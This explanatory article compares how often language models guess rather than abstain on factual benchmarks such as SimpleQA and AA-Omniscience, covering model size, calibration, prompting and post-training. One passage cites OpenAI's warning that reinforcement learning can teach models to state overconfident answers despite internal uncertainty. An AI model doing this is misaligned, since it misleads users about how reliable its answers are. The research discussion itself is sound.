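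The next generation did not follow the pattern. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) shows that o3 attempted practically every SimpleQA question. The card also gives results for PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people. The PersonQA abstentions and guess rates below assume that both published rates are shares of all questions, as on SimpleQA.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions | Guess rate |
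|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

On PersonQA, o3 made twice as many errors as o1, though it also gave more right answers. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. This doesn't explain why o3 was so much more likely to answer than o1, and OpenAI acknowledged that finding the cause would take more research.

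Per 100 PersonQA questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so its extra answers were better than wild guesses. The published figures don't show whether o3 also knew more than o1. If the two models knew equally much, o1 had been withholding answers with about a 41% chance of being right, and a user who minded errors only a little would have wanted them. If o3 knew more, part of the gain came from that knowledge, and its additional guesses were right less than 41% of the time.

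Reinforcement learning may have encouraged o3 to guess. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI warns that models may learn to be overconfident even when their reasoning indicates uncertainty, because success earns a high reward. OpenAI does not offer this as an explanation for o3's SimpleQA results, and o1 also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Still, the guess rates of OpenAI's reasoning models on SimpleQA now range from about 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini to 100% for o3. Reasoning may help a model detect its uncertainty, but whether it then abstains seems to depend on what else its training rewarded.

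### One instruction can remove most abstentions

In August 2026, Epoch AI tested how much the prompt affects abstention. It gave 12 models the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, first with no added instruction and then with each of nine instructions meant to discourage abstention. Without an added instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch AI chose a "guessing game" prompt, which reduced average abstention from 15% to under 1% among the models it re-evaluated.

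Most abstentions on a question asked without further instructions are therefore a default that a user can override. They don't show that the model is unable to produce an answer.

This matters for accuracy, because an abstention counts as a failure to know. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 18% of the bare questions, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 18% whatever it knew. If a model has accuracy C on the bare question, abstains on a share a, and would get a share q of those questions right if it had to answer, its accuracy under an instruction to guess is

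C + a × q

The instruction changes little for a model that almost never abstains, because a is close to zero, but it can make a large difference for a cautious model.

In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right and GPT-5 got 49% when given only the question. When told to guess, they got 46% and 50%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 4. Two-thirds of GPT-5's apparent lead in knowledge therefore came from Claude's reluctance to answer. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 seldom abstained, and the instruction didn't change their scores of 71% and 49%.

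Claude's penalty score of 7 and accuracy of 37% imply an error rate of about 30% and an abstention rate of about 33%. If the instruction to guess removed nearly all of these abstentions, Claude would have answered about 27% of the withheld questions correctly. That is three times GPT-5-mini's 9%, so Claude had more partial knowledge of the questions it declined. Some of those correct answers would have been lucky, so accuracy when a model is told to guess somewhat overstates what it knows.

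Prompts can also make models more careful. Kalai and colleagues told the same four models that abstaining would earn half a point, which is equivalent to a penalty of p = 1. All four then had higher penalty scores than when given only the question. GPT-5 rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4 from 2 to 22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 every model still scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

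Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state such a threshold when they ask a question, so models should still be tested without one too. Whether a model declines or guesses by default can also vary with the kind of question. In November 2025, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, which declined 64% of Epoch AI's questions, what "PGGB" stands for. It wrongly replied that PGGB was most commonly an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange.

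## Whether larger models guess less

The claim that larger models guess less can mean that they make fewer errors overall, that they have a lower guess rate, or that they are better calibrated. On SimpleQA, the largest model in a family usually makes fewer errors than the smallest. Larger models were also better calibrated in OpenAI's two calibration experiments from 2024. But their guess rates are more often higher than lower.

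### Large and small models from the same family

Most developers offer each generation of models in several sizes. Apart from size, these models differ less from each other than, say, Claude does from GPT. Wei and colleagues tested the 2024 models below on the full SimpleQA set, and Haas and colleagues tested the 2025 models on SimpleQA Verified. Each family's smallest model is listed first, and the guess rates are calculated from the published shares.

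| Family | Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Guess rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 (2024) | Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 21% |
| | Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 20% |
| | Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 48% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 99% |
| | GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 98% |
| o1 (2024) | o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 69% |
| | o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 84% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 36% |
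| | GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 28% |
| | GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 82% |
| | Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 96% |
| | Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 98% |
| Claude 4 (2025) | Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 24% |
| | Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 20% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the error rate fell in four families and rose in Claude 3 and GPT-5. The guess rate rose in four families, by 15 to 53 percentage points. It fell by less than a point from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, and by about four points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4. The guess rate also doesn't change steadily with size, since GPT-5 Mini guessed less than both the smaller GPT-5 Nano and the larger GPT-5.

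The developer mattered more than model size. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini are both small models that answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, but their guess rates were 21% and 99%.

GPT-5 answered almost three times as many questions correctly as GPT-5 Mini, but it also gave nearly twice as many wrong answers. If it had guessed at Mini's rate, its greater knowledge would have lowered its error rate to about 14% of the questions, about nine percentage points below Mini's. Its readiness to answer more often added 30 percentage points to that figure.

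Whether GPT-5 or Mini is the better model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 33.6 more right answers than Mini and 20.6 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the two tie when a wrong answer loses about 1.6 points, and GPT-5 scores higher when it loses less. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice for anyone who would accept an answer with less than a 62% chance of being right.

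In all six families, larger models were also more often correct when they gave an answer. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 24% for GPT-5 Nano to 54% for GPT-5, and from 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An answer from the larger model therefore deserves more trust, even though that model is less likely to abstain when it can't answer correctly.

### Two calibration experiments

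A model can be well calibrated and still answer every question, so guess rates do not measure calibration. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways, comparing GPT-4o and o1-preview with their mini versions.

In one experiment, researchers asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. They sorted the answers into 15 bands by stated confidence and checked what share of each band was correct. A perfectly calibrated model would be right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. Answers with higher stated confidence tended to be right more often, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

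Some of this advantage could come from knowledge alone. Suppose GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both claimed 80% confidence in every answer. At their usual accuracy, GPT-4o's confidence would exceed its accuracy by about 42 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 71. GPT-4o would look better calibrated, although neither model's confidence would distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The other experiment measured a model's confidence by how often it repeated an answer, rather than by the confidence it stated. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and took the most frequent answer. A model that names the same person 80 times out of 100 is in effect 80% confident, and if it is calibrated, about 80% of such answers are right. More frequent answers were more often right for every model, and the larger model in each pair was again better calibrated.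 For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy roughly matched. The method groups answers by matching their text, so it can wrongly count two wordings of the same answer as different answers.

These results cover only two pairs of OpenAI models, but they agree with earlier work. Wei and colleagues cite *Language models (mostly) know what they know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which found that calibration improved with the amount of computation used in training.

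A better-calibrated model does not necessarily guess less, because calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not whether it answers when its confidence is low. A model that is 30% confident on each of 100 questions, and would get 30 of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but it gives 70 wrong answers if it answers them all. Answering them all is also the best strategy if wrong answers carry no penalty. o1-preview had the best calibration in the second experiment, yet its guess rate in the ordinary test was 84%, compared with 69% for o1-mini. Both calibration experiments used a prompt that asked for a best guess, so they could not show when a model would abstain.

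### Whether a small model can know its limits more easily

OpenAI argues that a model doesn't need the intelligence of a larger model to avoid hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that a small model may more easily identify questions it can't answer. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can abstain from every question in that language. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

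This argument is compatible with the calibration experiments because it concerns what a small model could do. The experiments show that, in practice, OpenAI's small models of 2024 were less well calibrated than the large ones.

Partial knowledge can also raise a model's guess rate without making it less cautious. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models follow the same rule. On each question, they either have a 60% chance of being right and answer, or have no idea and abstain. The small model has a 60% chance on 10 questions out of 100. It gets six right and four wrong and abstains on 90, so its guess rate is 4 ÷ 94, or about 4%. The large model has a 60% chance on 80 questions. It gets 48 right and 32 wrong and abstains on 20, so its guess rate is 32 ÷ 52, or about 62%.

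However, deciding when to abstain is harder for a small model on SimpleQA than in the Māori example. A model can detect an unfamiliar language from the question itself, but a question about who won an engineering award looks much the same whether or not the model has learned the answer. The model therefore has to detect each gap in its knowledge separately.

Some small models in the table abstained often instead of guessing, but others did not. Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75% of questions and GPT-5 Nano on 58%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered about as few questions correctly, but abstained on only 1% and 16%.

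### AA-Omniscience: a test that asks models to abstain

SimpleQA's ordinary prompt gives a model no reason to prefer abstaining to a wrong answer. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues give models a reason by telling them to answer only if they are confident. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question asks which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

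In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a guess rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a guess rate of 26%. The main score adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. These figures work out to about −10 points per 100 questions for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, so Haiku scored higher even though it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly.

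GPT-5 and Haiku differ in much more than size, but Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues give a guess rate of 48% for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus, nearly twice that of Haiku, the smallest of the three. All three models had the same instruction to admit ignorance.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a better comparison because their developers publish the number of parameters. Among these models, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower guess rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which has nine billion parameters, had a better overall score than some models of similar or larger size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a guess rate of 51%, beat larger versions of the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2. Artificial Analysis now plots accuracy,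 overall score and guess rate against total parameters for open-weight models.

### The results of late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

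Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a guess rate of 15% on the old questions in September. On version 1.1, its rate is 4%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Comparing Argon's new rate with Astra's old one would therefore overstate the gap between them.

On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis lists Argon's guess rate as the lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. The news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon's rate as 4.2%. Voss may have confused the two Gemini models, or may have used the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is between 4% and 5% for Carbon. The 11% figure is the one to use because it comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran the test.

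Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Its guess rate was also higher than Argon's, but the published rates imply only two or three more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had guess rates of 50%. Carbon's results are evidence that a model can know a great deal and still usually abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

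The most accurate models are different ones. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the second highest (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

### What else differs between large and small models

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of the models in the family table, so their order there is based on names and prices. It is safe to assume that GPT-5 is larger than GPT-5 Mini, but nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. Elon Musk disclosed that xAI's Grok 4 has three trillion parameters, but that figure is of little use here without smaller models trained in the same way to compare it with.

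Post-training can also differ within a family, and it has a large effect on guessing. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test that builds its questions from a database of linked facts, includes two open models of almost the same size, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. Their guess rates work out to 49% and 96%, a gap almost as large as the one between GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.

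An update to a single model can change its guess rate by more than the gap that remains between it and a much more expensive model. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, at the same list price. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the guess rate on the older version of AA-Omniscience fell from 60% to 54%, three points above that of the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not said whether the update changed the model's size, but the unchanged price suggests that it did not.

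Prompts may affect small and large models differently. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds that models abstain too often when "Unknown" is an option. The effect emerges when developers train a model to follow instructions, and it can be weaker in larger models. If the AA-Omniscience prompt works in a similar way, some of Claude 4.5 Haiku's abstentions may be due to the prompt's wording rather than uncertainty about the answer.

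A model's guess rate also depends on which questions it fails to answer correctly. Of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 Mini failed 827 and GPT-5 failed 491. The questions GPT-5 failed are probably harder on average. This could lower its guess rate if it declines more often when it has never encountered the subject, or raise it if it has learned just enough about the subject to produce a plausible wrong answer. Comparing the two models only on questions that both failed would remove much of this difference, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to do so.

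### Studies that come close to isolating size

Meta's Llama 3.1 models have published sizes and broadly similar training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight is not given. On average, size had almost no effect on how often the models abstained when they should have.

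The study also compared training stages at roughly constant size by testing saved versions of Tülu 3, a model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Post-training overall improved abstention on most kinds of questions, though not on those with missing context. Its last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, made abstention worse. In this study, training changed abstention more clearly than size did.

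Other evidence suggests that larger models do guess less. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests whether models that answer questions about their physical surroundings abstain when they should. Within two families of Alibaba's Qwen models, larger versions did so more reliably. The pattern did not hold across different model designs, which the paper attributes to differences in training.

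Neither study establishes whether larger models guess less on SimpleQA. Recognising that a question lacks a necessary detail is a different skill from recognising that one has not learned a fact, so a model could be good at the first and still invent an answer about an obscure award.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would train models of several sizes on the same text, then give them the same post-training and prompt. They would first record which questions each model declined to answer by default, then require every model to answer every question. They would then compare how often each model had guessed by default on the questions that all the models got wrong when required to answer. Several training runs at each size would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

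Measuring how well each model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't would require a further step. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that a fair comparison must hold the share of questions answered fixed, whereas a model trained to abstain has a single built-in rate. Its method trains a model only for accuracy and uses a separate confidence estimate to decide when to abstain. Researchers could then set every model to answer, for example, half of the questions. Since the larger models would know more, the useful comparison would be the difference in accuracy between the answers each model gave and those it withheld.

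The hardest part would be deciding what counts as the same post-training. If the training examples teach the models to reply "I don't know" to questions the small model cannot answer, they would teach a larger model, which may know many of the answers, to withhold them. If the examples instead supply answers that only the larger model has learned, they may teach the small one to guess. The alternative is to choose each model's examples according to what it knows, which applies the same rule to both models but gives them different training data.
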